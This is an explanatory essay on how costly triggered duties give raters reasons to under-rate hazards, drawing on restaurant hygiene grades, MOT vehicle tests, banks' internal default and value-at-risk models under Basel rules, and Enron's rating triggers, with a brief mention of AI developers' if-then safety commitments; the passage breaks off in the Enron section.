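# How Costly Duties Attached to Hazard Ratings Push the Ratings Down

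## How a duty attached to a hazard rating can push the rating down

A hazard rating is a level or number for how dangerous something is. Hurricanes, nuclear accidents, bank loans and disease outbreaks all have such ratings, and some AI developers now rate their own models. Many ratings, once they reach a certain level, require somebody to do something expensive, such as evacuate a coast, shut a reactor, hold more capital or delay a product. Such an obligation is a triggered duty, and whoever pays for it has a reason to prefer a lower rating.

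Restaurant hygiene grades in Las Vegas are a small-scale example of a duty attached to a hazard rating. An inspector from the Southern Nevada Health District visits each restaurant unannounced at least once a year and gives demerits for breaches of the health code. Ten demerits or fewer earn an A, 11 to 20 a B, and 21 to 40 a C, and the district closes any restaurant with more than 40. The letter is the hazard rating, and the thresholds, where the rating moves to the next level, are 10, 20 and 40 demerits. The inspector is the rater, who assigns the rating, and the restaurant is the cost bearer, which pays for the triggered duty. A restaurant with a B or a C must pay a fine, face another inspection within 15 working days and display the grade to customers. *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (Makofske 2022) puts the fines for 2011 to 2020 at $118 for a B, $477 for a C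 and $716 for a closure, so the eleventh demerit cost a restaurant much more than the tenth.

Here one party assigns the rating and another bears the cost of the duty. A bank that estimates its own risk, or an AI company that tests its own model, does both.

Authorities often have good reasons to set in advance what each hazard rating requires, rather than decide case by case. One is speed. A governor with a hurricane two days away has no time to negotiate over what a forecast obliges the state to do. Another is predictability, as in Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars, the MOT. Until May 2018, testers judged for themselves which defects to mark as dangerous. Since then they have followed a list, which was introduced for consistency, according to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's *How the new MOT defect categories will work* (2018). Owners can look up what each level means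 for them. A "major" or "dangerous" defect fails the car, and driving one that failed for a dangerous defect can bring a fine of up to £2,500, according to the official guidance *Getting an MOT*.

The remaining reason is that people commit more readily to burdensome precautions while the burden is remote. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes promises under which an AI developer must have certain protections in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Developers call that level of ability a capability threshold, and they call the published policy that links it to safeguards a safety framework. Such a promise is appealing partly because it need not slow anything down until the ability appears. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) adds that if a company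 announces beforehand what abilities it expects and who will test for them, outsiders can check afterwards whether it did as it said.

But a conditional promise also postpones the cost of the duty. The duty costs almost nothing until a rating triggers it, and the rater can foresee that cost when choosing the rating.

### The rater's choice

Weather forecasters have a simple model for decisions of this sort. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it with a regional governor who may order an evacuation. Evacuating costs C. A hurricane that strikes an unprepared city costs L. If the forecast gives the hurricane a probability p, the expected loss from doing nothing is p times L, so the governor should evacuate when pL is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by L, when

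p > C/L.

If evacuation costs a tenth of what the hurricane would, the governor should order it if the hurricane's probability is above 10%. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, cite a version of this rule from 1922. More recently, *GenCast* (2023) used it to value the forecasts of a machine-learning weather model, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions without consistent critical slowing down* (2026) used it to value warnings of icy roads.

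The same inequality describes a rater if its terms are defined from the rater's position. Then p is the rater's private estimate of the probability that the hazard is above the threshold, C is the burden on the rater of declaring it, and L is the harm to the rater from missing it. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it affects the rater through lawsuits, blame or a bad conscience.

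Suppose a missed hazard does total harm of 1,000, in whatever unit, and the rater bears 5% of it. L is then 50. For society as a whole the loss is the full 1,000, which gives very different points at which to act:

| Cost of declaring (C) | Rater declares above (C/50) | Society would act above (C/1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 40 | 80% | 4% |
| 60 | never | 6% |

In the middle row, a rater who thinks the hazard is as likely as not faces an average cost of 25 for staying silent and 40 for declaring, so the rater stays silent. That silence saves society 40 but exposes it to an expected loss of 500. The rater has calculated correctly and may not have lied.

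Once C passes 50, no evidence can justify declaring, because declaring costs more than even a certain loss of 50. No test result could then change the rater's choice, so a better test is worthless to the rater, who has little reason to pay for good measurement. Similarly, Palmer and Richardson found that their centre's single high-resolution weather forecast had no value for users whose C/L was very high or very low, who did as well or better by relying on the historical frequency of the event.

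The gap in the table arises because the rater bears a larger share of the cost than of the harm. If the rater bears a fraction k of the cost and a fraction s of the harm, the rater's threshold is k/s times society's. In the example, k is 1 and s is 0.05, so the rater doesn't declare a hazard until its probability is twenty times society's threshold. A rater who bore only 5% of the cost would declare at 1% and 4%, as society would. A rater who would be blamed for a disaster but bears none of the cost of a false alarm has the opposite incentive, to rate everything high.

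The numbers rest on assumptions that real cases break. They assume that the duty fully prevents the harm. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be 40% for the rater with C = 10 and 2% for society. They also assume that the rater bears all of C, and that C is the same whether or not the hazard was real. Money, reputation and injury are assumed to fit on one scale, and the rater is assumed to be risk-neutral and to make a single decision with no option to wait. Finally, the numbers assume that nobody punishes the rater separately for missing a hazard. A penalty would raise L, but it would have to add 950 on average to bring the rater's thresholds down to society's. If investigators catch one missed hazard in ten, the fine has to be 9,500.

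The assumption about who pays fits the restaurant inspectors poorly, because they pay none of the fine. Taken literally, this makes C zero, so they should report everything. But C can include costs that other people impose on the rater. Makofske cites interviews in which inspectors in Los Angeles described great pressure from restaurant owners after the county began posting grades, and suggests sympathy or favouritism as further motives.

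### Routes to a lower rating

In practice, a rater can often influence both p and the threshold, which the model treats as fixed. Under-rating means assigning a lower level than the rater's own evidence supports, or assigning the right level late. It seldom requires an outright false statement.

Many ratings are calculated, and the rater may have some freedom to choose the inputs. Using a calmer historical period, a smaller assumed loss or a milder accident scenario lowers the rating, and each choice may be defensible on its own. This is an obvious concern where banks use their own models to set their capital.

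The rater can also test less thoroughly. In Las Vegas, the least serious breaches, which the district calls good-practices violations, come last on the inspection form. An inspector who has already counted ten demerits may reach that section knowing that one more would lose the restaurant its A. Makofske points out that the inspector can then leave breaches off the report or stop looking for them. The extreme case is the "ghost MOT", a pass certificate for a car the tester has never seen. DVSA's *How we're tackling MOT fraud* reports 32 successful prosecutions for MOT malpractice of all kinds in 2024–25, up from 20 in 2021–22.

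Even a detailed rulebook leaves a grey zone, where the evidence shows neither that a hazard has crossed a threshold nor that it hasn't. Under the MOT rules, for example, a brake fluid leak can be major or dangerous, and the tester picks whichever of two descriptions fits it better. If every close call gets the rating with the lighter duty, the ratings drift down even though no single one is clearly wrong.

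Delay is harder to object to, because a careful person would normally ask for one more test. Delay postpones C, and the hazard may pass in the meantime. Relabelling keeps the finding on record but puts it in a category with no duty attached. For example, an MOT tester may record a defective part as an "advisory", the category for parts that will soon become defective, and the owner then doesn't have to repair it.

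Redefinition changes what a level means or requires without changing the individual ratings. NBC San Diego reported that San Diego County cut its deduction for a major hygiene violation from eight points to four. Las Vegas made a comparable change in January 2013, when it cut the penalty for each good-practices violation from one demerit to none. Such changes may well be justified. The Las Vegas district wanted its grades to track the risk of food poisoning more closely, and minor untidiness is a poor indicator of that risk. But outsiders can find it hard to tell a sound revision from one made for convenience.

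When a rating rule becomes stricter, inspectors can offset it by scoring violations more leniently. In Los Angeles County, a restaurant starts with 100 points and keeps its A if it has at least 90, so a restaurant with two four-point violations used to get an A with 92. In 2017 the county added a three-point penalty for having more than one four-point violation, which lowers that restaurant's score to 89 and its grade to a B. For some violations, however, inspectors choose between a two-point and a four-point deduction according to severity. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimated that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the two-point deduction where the new rule put a grade at stake.

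### Measuring a hazard and deciding what to do about it

In the inequality p > C/L, p is a measurement, and C/L is the threshold for deciding whether to act. The harm from false alarms can properly influence that decision, because evacuations and shutdowns are themselves harmful and people stop obeying warnings after repeated false alarms.

Roulston and Smith calculated when Aesop's shepherd boy should cry wolf. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, an alarm costs $60, while three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf at any probability above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms might then be false. The villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms, so Roulston and Smith added a compliance rate that falls as false alarms become more common. If forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%,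 compliance is proportional to the warning threshold, and protection costs little relative to the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. Britain's weather service was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. A high threshold can therefore serve the public as well as the person issuing the warning, but for rare events and audiences very impatient with false alarms, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5%.

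None of this is a reason to change p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% but publishes 5% because evacuation is expensive has secretly made the governor's decision. If the forecaster had published 30% and advised against evacuating, the governor could have disagreed, and so could the hospital whose patients take two days to move. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should publish probabilities and stay out of the decision, unless they are prepared to state and defend their assumptions about the users' costs and patience.

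Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether anyone can cleanly separate the two. Richard Rudner held in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, that the evidence is never complete, and that how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. One should want more evidence before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than before accepting a claim that would do no harm if wrong. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, arguing that their job is to assign probabilities and that other people can do the accepting. Rudner had anticipated this reply and thought it only moved the problem, since to state a probability is to accept a hypothesis about what the probability is. Isaac Levi later objected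 that accepting something as true is different from acting on it, one of several objections listed in the overview *Inductive Risk*.

Rudner has a point about hazard ratings. A level is coarser than a probability, and a rule such as "level 3 if the defect is present" is incomplete until someone specifies how sure the rater must be. Whoever sets that threshold may reasonably weigh false alarms, but it matters who sets it and when. If a rater privately believes the defect is 80% likely to be present, a lower level is under-rating when the rule requires "more likely than not" but correct when it requires 90%. If the rule doesn't specify a threshold, the rater can choose one while making the rating, knowing what the higher level would cost, and an outsider will struggle to tell caution from self-interest.

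### Telling under-rating from honest error

When a hazard rated as unlikely occurs, that is weak evidence that the rater was dishonest or mistaken. Among hazards that an honest, well-calibrated rater puts at 10%, about one in ten will occur, and each of those ratings will look like a mistake afterwards. Roulston and Smith make the same point about false alarms. Even perfect probability forecasts produce them, so nobody can judge a single forecast by its outcome. For the same reason, a rater who correctly believes the risk is 30% but publishes 5% will seem to have been right about seven times in ten, because the hazard will not occur.

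Forecasts can be tested when there are many of them. If a rater gives each of a hundred unrelated hazards a 5% chance, about five should occur, and twenty would show that the estimates were too low. This test requires stated probabilities, because a hazard level alone does not show how likely the rater thought the event was. It also requires far more events than nuclear accidents or bank collapses will ever provide. Even then, the test can show bias but not motive, since a rater can be sincere and still consistently too optimistic.

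Another approach is to have two raters assess the same object, preferably with only one of them exposed to the cost. In 2023–24 government examiners retested 1,487 randomly chosen vehicles just after their MOT. What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars* reports that the examiners thought 10.7% had wrongly passed and 3.0% had wrongly failed. The gap doesn't prove that testers went easy on their customers, because careless testers with no motive would also produce one. Overlooking a worn tyre takes only a moment's inattention, whereas a wrongful failure requires seeing a fault that isn't there or misjudging one that is. Garages that also do repairs stand to gain from failing a car.

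Bunching, an implausible pile-up of reported values just on the less burdensome side of a threshold, is more telling, because carelessness wouldn't explain why scores stop at 10. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* gives the example of firms that report earnings just below the level where a tax or a costly regulation begins. In Las Vegas before 2013, the worst score that still earned a given grade was also the most common score within that grade. After good-practices violations stopped counting, totals calculated the old way were spread much more smoothly around 10, 20 and 40. But the inspectors might have reported accurately even when scores bunched, because restaurants might have aimed for ten demerits and achieved it.

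We can distinguish those interpretations by comparing cases that differ in who gains. If self-interest or pressure is at work, the distortion should grow with the value of a lower rating and disappear when a lower rating has no value. Dartmouth's summary of Eric Zitzewitz's survey *Forensic Economics* (2012) describes a comparison of ski resorts' snow reports with those of government weather stations. The resorts reported more snow, and the gap widened at weekends, particularly at resorts within driving distance of a big city. A badly placed snow gauge would not explain the weekend difference, because its error would not depend on the day of the week.

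Makofske's main result follows the same logic. After a 2013 change, good-practices violations no longer counted toward the grade but inspectors still recorded them, so he could compare inspections before and after. He looked at restaurants that were close to losing an A because they already had 8 to 10 demerits from more serious breaches. Based on the pattern elsewhere in the data, inspectors should have found about two good-practices violations in each, but before 2013 they reported about 1.2. The shortfall was roughly 31% to 33% at 8 demerits, 44% to 45% at 9, and 90% at 10, where one more violation would have lost the restaurant its A. Of the 40 inspectors with enough inspections to examine individually, 33 showed the effect. The evidence gave little support to the alternative explanation, that restaurants aimed for the threshold. Of 1,670 restaurants that had narrowly earned an A in this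 way and had more than one inspection in the period, 86% did so only once, whereas restaurants skilled at it would be expected to repeat it. Inspectors also reported fewer violations near the B threshold, and it is hard to believe that restaurants aim for a B.

This is strong evidence about inspectors as a group, but it took more than 100,000 inspections to get. When someone rates a hazard only once, there is no distribution to examine and often no second rater, so the remaining evidence is internal documents, such as a draft with a higher number, an engineer's memo, or an email about what a declaration would cost. These can show what the rater's own evidence supported at the time, which is central to the definition of under-rating. But one worried employee's opinion is not the organisation's considered view, and the documents that become public usually do so through a lawsuit, an inquiry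 or a leak, each of which exposes a different selection of them. A rater who expects a court to read the file may also deliberately put less in it.

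## Banks that estimate their own risk and set their own capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it doesn't have to pay back, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Suppose a bank has lent out €100 million, of which €92 million came from depositors and other creditors and €8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders lose most of their stake and the depositors lose nothing. If the losses reach €10 million, the bank can't pay everyone it owes. Regulators therefore require banks to have a minimum amount of capital.

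Banks generally want to hold less capital than regulators want them to. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift part of a failed bank's losses onto others, while shareholders keep the profits of the good years. A given profit is also a higher return if shareholders have put in less money. When the minimum capital requirement depends on how risky the loans are, and the bank itself estimates that risk, a higher estimate raises the bank's own requirement.

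### How a default estimate becomes a capital charge

The international rules on bank capital come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. Its first agreement, Basel I (1988), sorted assets into broad groups and gave each group a risk weight between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and needed capital of at least 8% of that total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital however risky the borrower was. This gave banks an incentive to lend to riskier companies, whose loans paid more interest but required no extra capital.

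Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to correct this. A bank could stay with a standard approach, which kept the 100% weight for companies without an external credit rating, or apply to use its own estimates. The most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will default within the next year. Others include the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default. In the "foundation" version of the rules, the bank estimates only the probability of default, and the regulator supplies standard values for the rest. In the "advanced" version, the bank estimates all of them. Under both versions, a supervisor has to approve the bank's models before the bank can use them.

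A formula then turns the estimates into a capital charge. It works out how many similar borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse, and requires enough capital to cover the losses beyond those of an ordinary year. If the bank estimates a probability of default of 0.38%, the formula puts the default rate in the very bad year at about 8.33%. With the standard assumption that a bank loses 45% of a defaulted loan, and a factor of about 1.45 that mostly reflects a maturity of two and a half years, the charge is

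(8.33% − 0.38%) × 45% × 1.45 ≈ 5.19% of the loan.

For an unsecured loan of €10 million, two different estimates of the same borrower's risk lead to these requirements:

| Basis of the charge | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | 100% | €800,000 |
| Bank estimates 0.54% | 76% | €609,000 |
| Bank estimates 0.38% | 65% | €519,000 |

The lower estimate reduces the required capital by €90,000, or about 15%, so €1 million of capital supports about €19.3 million of such loans instead of about €16.4 million. It is hard to tell from experience which estimate is right, because among 1,000 such companies the lower one implies about four defaults a year and the higher one about five.

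Any reduction in a bank's risk estimate lowers the capital it must hold, whereas a restaurant inspector's leniency matters only if it moves the score across a threshold. Because the capital formula has no thresholds, researchers can't detect under-rating by looking for bunching, and have had to compare estimates that determined a bank's capital with estimates that didn't.

### The same German companies under two sets of rules

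Germany's introduction of Basel II made such a comparison possible. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, *Journal of Finance*, 2022) used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample, all of them large, applied to use their own risk estimates, but they made about half of the loans.

These banks had to move their loan portfolios to the new rules one after another, and each submitted a plan covering up to five years. Before a portfolio could move, the supervisor had to approve its risk model, and the bank had to have used that model internally for at least three years. Supervisors had hundreds of models to examine and took them roughly in the order they arrived. So for several years, a bank's capital charge depended on its default estimates for some loans but not for others. The bank reported estimates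 to the supervisor for both groups and couldn't move individual loans between them.

The default rates that followed were quite different from the estimates for one group only:

| Year | New rules: estimated | New rules: actual | Old rules: estimated | Old rules: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 2009 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
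| 2011 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2012 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Banks' risk estimates were too low every year when used to set capital charges, while those not used for that purpose were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards.

The reported size of the shortfall differs between versions of the paper. The abstract of Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), a working paper with the same title, gives a range of 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The abstract of Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) omits this range, and the yearly figures in the final manuscript give shortfalls of 0.3 to 1.5 points, with an average of about 0.8. The authors also softened a claim about losses. Their summary of an earlier draft for the Cato Institute described loan losses as significantly higher under the new rules. In the final manuscript, the losses that banks first recorded on individual loans are nearly equal, at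 0.51% under the new rules and 0.49% under the old. A clear difference, of 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points, appears only after banks' later corrections to whole portfolios.

Comparing averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of the 45 banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new rules. A company's probability of defaulting in the next year doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, and in Germany a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all of them, so the two banks should have made similar estimates. But for the same company in the same year, estimates under the new rules were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%, which is where the two estimates in the worked example come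 from.

### Where a lower estimate was worth more

If banks were responding to the capital charge, the gap between estimated and actual default rates should be larger where a lower estimate saved more capital. The capital requirement rises steeply at low probabilities of default and more slowly at higher ones, so a slightly lower estimate saves the most capital on the safest-looking borrowers. When loans under the new rules were sorted into four equal groups by estimated risk, the safest group had an average estimate of 0.06% and an actual default rate of 0.53%, about nine times as high. In the riskiest group, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the safest group from 1.9 to 6.1 per 100 of unsecured lending. Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

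The study's most striking numbers are probably not its most reliable. Sorting loans by the banks' own estimates puts many accidental underestimates into the lowest group, so some of this pattern would appear even if banks made only honest errors. That would also inflate the €34.7 billion figure. A better comparison sorts companies by their average estimate across banks when they first appear in the data. Under-reporting was still greater for safer companies, but only modestly. It was about 6.8% larger for a company a quarter of the way up the risk scale than for one three-quarters of the way up.

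Banks short of capital also had more to gain from low risk estimates. When several banks lent to the same company under the new rules, those with less capital gave estimates roughly 2% lower for each percentage point of difference in their capital ratios. Estimates were also lower at banks that depended more on lending for their income. This comparison uses only loans under the new rules, so it doesn't depend on which portfolios banks moved first.

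The interest rates are the best evidence of what the banks believed. Loans under the new rules had lower estimated risk but higher interest, averaging 8.8% against 7.9%. Even for the same company in the same year, the rate was one to two percentage points higher, depending on the statistical controls. Behn and colleagues concluded that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it but did not report it, which would be under-rating rather than honest error. But the register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts. The same-company comparison also has only 1,677 observations, and two loans to one company can differ in other ways that affect the interest rate.

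Banks' estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans came under the new rules, perhaps because a supervisor would have noticed a sudden drop. The problem was in new lending. Among loans that ended up under the new rules, those made in the year after the reform had a shortfall about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and about 1 point larger in 2010, than those made in the year before. Loans that stayed under the old rules showed no such difference. The larger shortfall may come from judgements about a company's management or competitive position, which some models use alongside its accounts. A loan officer who has doubts about a company may leave them out if entering them would make the loan more expensive for the bank. This makes the inputs more favourable without changing the approved model. The paper states that it is not suggesting outright fraud.

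### Other explanations for the German results

Early problems with new models are a poor explanation for the low risk estimates. Banks had to begin with the portfolios for which they had the most data and the best models, and those models were better at ranking borrowers by their risk of default. They still underestimated the overall level of risk, while the weaker models awaiting approval did not have this bias.

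The financial crisis is a more plausible explanation. Banks estimate default rates from past data, so their estimates will be too low when the economy turns down. The crisis probably explains part of the shortfall in 2008, which was the largest of the five years. It doesn't explain why the shortfall persisted through 2012, after the German economy had recovered, or why the same banks' estimates for their other loans were not too low in those years.

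More borrowers defaulted, which suggests that the lower estimates were not correct. If the estimates had fallen because banks moved their safest loans first or became better at choosing safe borrowers, fewer borrowers would have defaulted.

Another possible explanation is a "winner's curse". Several banks may assess a company honestly, some too optimistically and some too pessimistically, and the most optimistic one is likely to offer the best terms and get the business. The risk estimates on the loans made would then be too low on average, even though no bank had deliberately lowered its estimates. The capital rules would still have played a part, because they let the optimistic bank offer a cheaper loan. Behn and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. Their main reply is based on interest rates, since a bank that won business through optimism would be expected to charge less than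 its rivals. The strength of that reply depends on a small sample of inferred rates.

Risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher under the advanced version of the rules, which left more of the estimates to the bank, than under the foundation version. This is some evidence against the idea that supervisors caused the problem by making banks stick to approved models, because banks with more freedom should then have done better. But the differences were often not statistically significant after controlling for the bank and the borrower.

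The evidence that the capital charge lowered the estimates is strong, but there is weaker evidence that bankers lowered them knowingly. The distinction matters little for the banks' safety, because the capital was missing either way. Higher interest income might have made up for the shortfall if the banks had kept the money, but the 45 banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders. They also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that stayed with the standard approach.

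The supervisors had a harder job than the researchers because they assessed each model separately, with far fewer defaults to learn from, and did not see interest rates.

### Trading losses that exceeded the banks' own estimates

Banks also estimate the risk of the securities and currencies they trade. Their usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The capital requirement is normally three times the value-at-risk over ten days, so a lower estimate again reduces the capital a bank must hold. The estimate is much easier to check than a loan's probability of default, because it can be compared with the gain or loss on every trading day.

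In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted breaches, or days when losses exceeded a bank's own estimate, at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. If a bank's estimates are accurate, breaches should occur on about 1% of days, or 0.63 times in a quarter of about 63 trading days. This holds however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher estimate. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter, but they were concentrated in the quarters after a bank had become short of capital. When a bank started a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng calculate that such a bank under-reported its risk by about 20% and held a fifth less capital than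 it needed for trading.

The crisis is a bigger problem for this study than for the German one. Breaches averaged 1.52 per quarter in 2007–2009, against 0.09 in the five years before and 0.15 in the four years after. The study compared banks within the same quarter, so market turmoil that hit every bank equally can't explain the result. But some banks may have been less prepared than others, and these could have lost capital and had their models fail at the same time without deliberately understating their risk. The effect of low capital was concentrated in the quarters when the banking system was under most stress. Raising new capital also costs most in those quarters, so the pattern fits both poor preparation and deliberate understatement.

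To separate them, Begley and colleagues used the penalties for inaccurate models. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in a "green" zone and keeps the multiplier of three. With five to nine, it enters a "yellow" zone, where it has to defend its model to the supervisor and the multiplier rises. At ten, the multiplier reaches four and the supervisor may withdraw permission to use the model. A bank on the edge of the yellow zone has a stronger reason to avoid another breach than a bank already in it. Banks with up to three breaches in the previous three quarters, which could expect to stay green, averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter. Banks with four to eight averaged 2.38.

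That is a large difference, but only 24 observations fall in the higher group, and a bank with a poor model would also have many breaches followed by more. The authors argue that model quality should not change abruptly at the threshold. When they kept only banks with two to seven earlier breaches, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. That is still a wide range of banks to treat as equally competent, so the threshold test is weaker evidence than it appears. The evidence linking low capital to later breaches is stronger.

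The penalty seems to have discouraged banks from understating their risk in calm times. Before the crisis, they had about a seventh of the breaches that accurate estimates would produce, which suggests they were overstating their risk, possibly to stay safely in the green zone. But understating risk lowers a bank's required capital immediately, and the penalty comes later. A bank that urgently needs capital may understate its risk now and accept a multiplier up to a third higher next year, when it hopes capital will be cheaper.

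### Different banks rating the same loan

Large corporate loans in the United States often come from a group of banks, and each bank estimates the borrower's risk separately. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared those estimates for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013, using confidential reports from 15 banks. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate of the banks reporting on that loan.

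Some banks' default estimates were consistently low and others' were consistently high, with bank averages ranging from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. On average, a bank's estimate of the probability of default was 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point decrease in its main capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates differed by as much as one percentage point between banks with little capital and banks with plenty, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third.

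Every bank was assessing the same loan at the same time, so neither the crisis nor differences between borrowers can explain the result. The design does not show which bank was right, because the authors compared the estimates with each other and not with later defaults. The relationship held when the authors followed individual banks over time, so it cannot be explained by low-capital banks being permanently more relaxed about risk. It was stronger for larger loans and for loans to private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict a low estimate. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks set interest rates using information they had left out of their estimates.

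Plosser and Santos also considered whether these banks were choosier and joined only the loans they thought safe. The result held when they controlled for how many of the available loans a bank had joined. It was larger among newly made loans for which the bank was the lead lender, a role that leaves less room to choose among loans. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), has the same main conclusion.

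Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period and were not yet using the estimates to set their capital. A model that produced low estimates would save these banks capital only after the trial ended.

The American and German studies also disagree about where the effect is largest. In Germany, under-reporting was greatest for the safest borrowers, which the authors attributed to the capital formula being steepest there. In the United States, low capital had the most effect on estimates for the riskiest borrowers. The authors' explanation was that the formula is flattest there, so a bank has to cut the estimate further to save the same amount of capital. If the same curve can explain both patterns, neither is a strong test of the theory. Measurement may explain part of the difference, since the main German comparison is in percentages and the American one is in percentage points, and a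 20% cut is many more points for a risky borrower. The link between scarce capital and lower risk estimates is better evidence, because all three studies found it with different data.

### Inspecting the models and limiting the saving

Regulators have responded in two ways. One is to inspect the models more thoroughly. In 2017 the European Central Bank, which by then supervised many of the banks in the German study, began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. It reported in 2021 that the review had increased risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, which at 8% means €22 billion more capital. The increase shows that many models had produced figures lower than the supervisor would accept, but it does not show why the figures were low.

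Regulators can also limit how much capital a bank saves by lowering its estimates. Basel III, a further set of rules that the Basel Committee completed in 2017, includes an "output floor": a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Supervisors can apply this limit without knowing the true probability of default. If all of a bank's loans were like the €10 million loan above, the floor would require €580,000 of capital for each. Lowering the estimate from 0.54% to 0.38% would then save €29,000 instead of €90,000, and lowering it further would save nothing more.

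However, a bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold the same €580,000, so the floor removes some of its reason to prefer safe borrowers. Internal models were supposed to correct this fault in Basel I. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank above it still gains from every lower estimate. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors design the models would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to any fixed model. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig favour simpler requirements such as a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and uses no risk estimates.

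The European Union began phasing in the output floor in January 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach the full 72.5% in 2030. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version of the rules in January 2025 until January 2027. In the United States, regulators withdrew a disputed 2023 plan and issued three new proposals in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). That May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new American plan had no deadline. Without one, banks' risk departments were expected to struggle to get the money to prepare.

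## Enron and credit ratings that trigger repayment

Unlike a bank that sets its capital from its own risk estimates, a borrower gets its credit rating from an outside agency, but it still bears the cost of a bad one. The American energy company Enron had signed contracts that obliged it to repay billions of dollars early if its rating fell. All three main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, rated its debt as a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001.

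### The investment-grade line

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, so a high credit rating is a low hazard rating. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and lower grades to D, for default, with pluses and minuses marking finer steps. On Moody's scale, Baa1, Baa2 and Baa3 correspond to BBB+, BBB and BBB−. Debt rated BBB− or better is "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade" or "junk". In *Testimony of Ronald M. Barone* (2002), S&P's manager for Enron reported that 6.64% of issuers first rated BBB had defaulted within fifteen years, compared with 19.52% of those first rated BB.

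American bank regulators began to use ratings in the 1930s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, made brokers value junk bonds at a larger discount when calculating their capital. By 2002 at least eight federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and regulations referred to ratings from SEC-recognised agencies, according to *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. A company that lost its investment grade therefore lost many potential lenders, whatever those lenders thought of it.

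Investors used to pay for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Photocopiers undermined that business, and around 1970 the agencies began to charge the companies they rated, typically 0.02% or 0.03% of the sum a company was raising. This gives an agency a reason to please its customers, but a single customer may have little influence. John Diaz, a Moody's managing director, testified that Moody's got over 85% of its revenue from issuers and less than a quarter of 1% from Enron (*Testimony of John Diaz*, 2002). The Senate staff doubted that the fees had much effect, because companies needed ratings and had only three agencies to choose from.

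Private lenders also use ratings, through contract terms called rating triggers. A rating trigger makes a debt repayable early, or requires the borrower to provide collateral, if the borrower's rating falls to a stated level. It lets a lender get out early without watching the borrower closely. But if many lenders have triggers at the same level, they all demand money at once, when the borrower will find it hardest to raise.

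Enron had at least three large ones:

| Debt | Amount | What made it repayable |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey trust | $2.4 billion | A low share price and a junk rating from any one agency |
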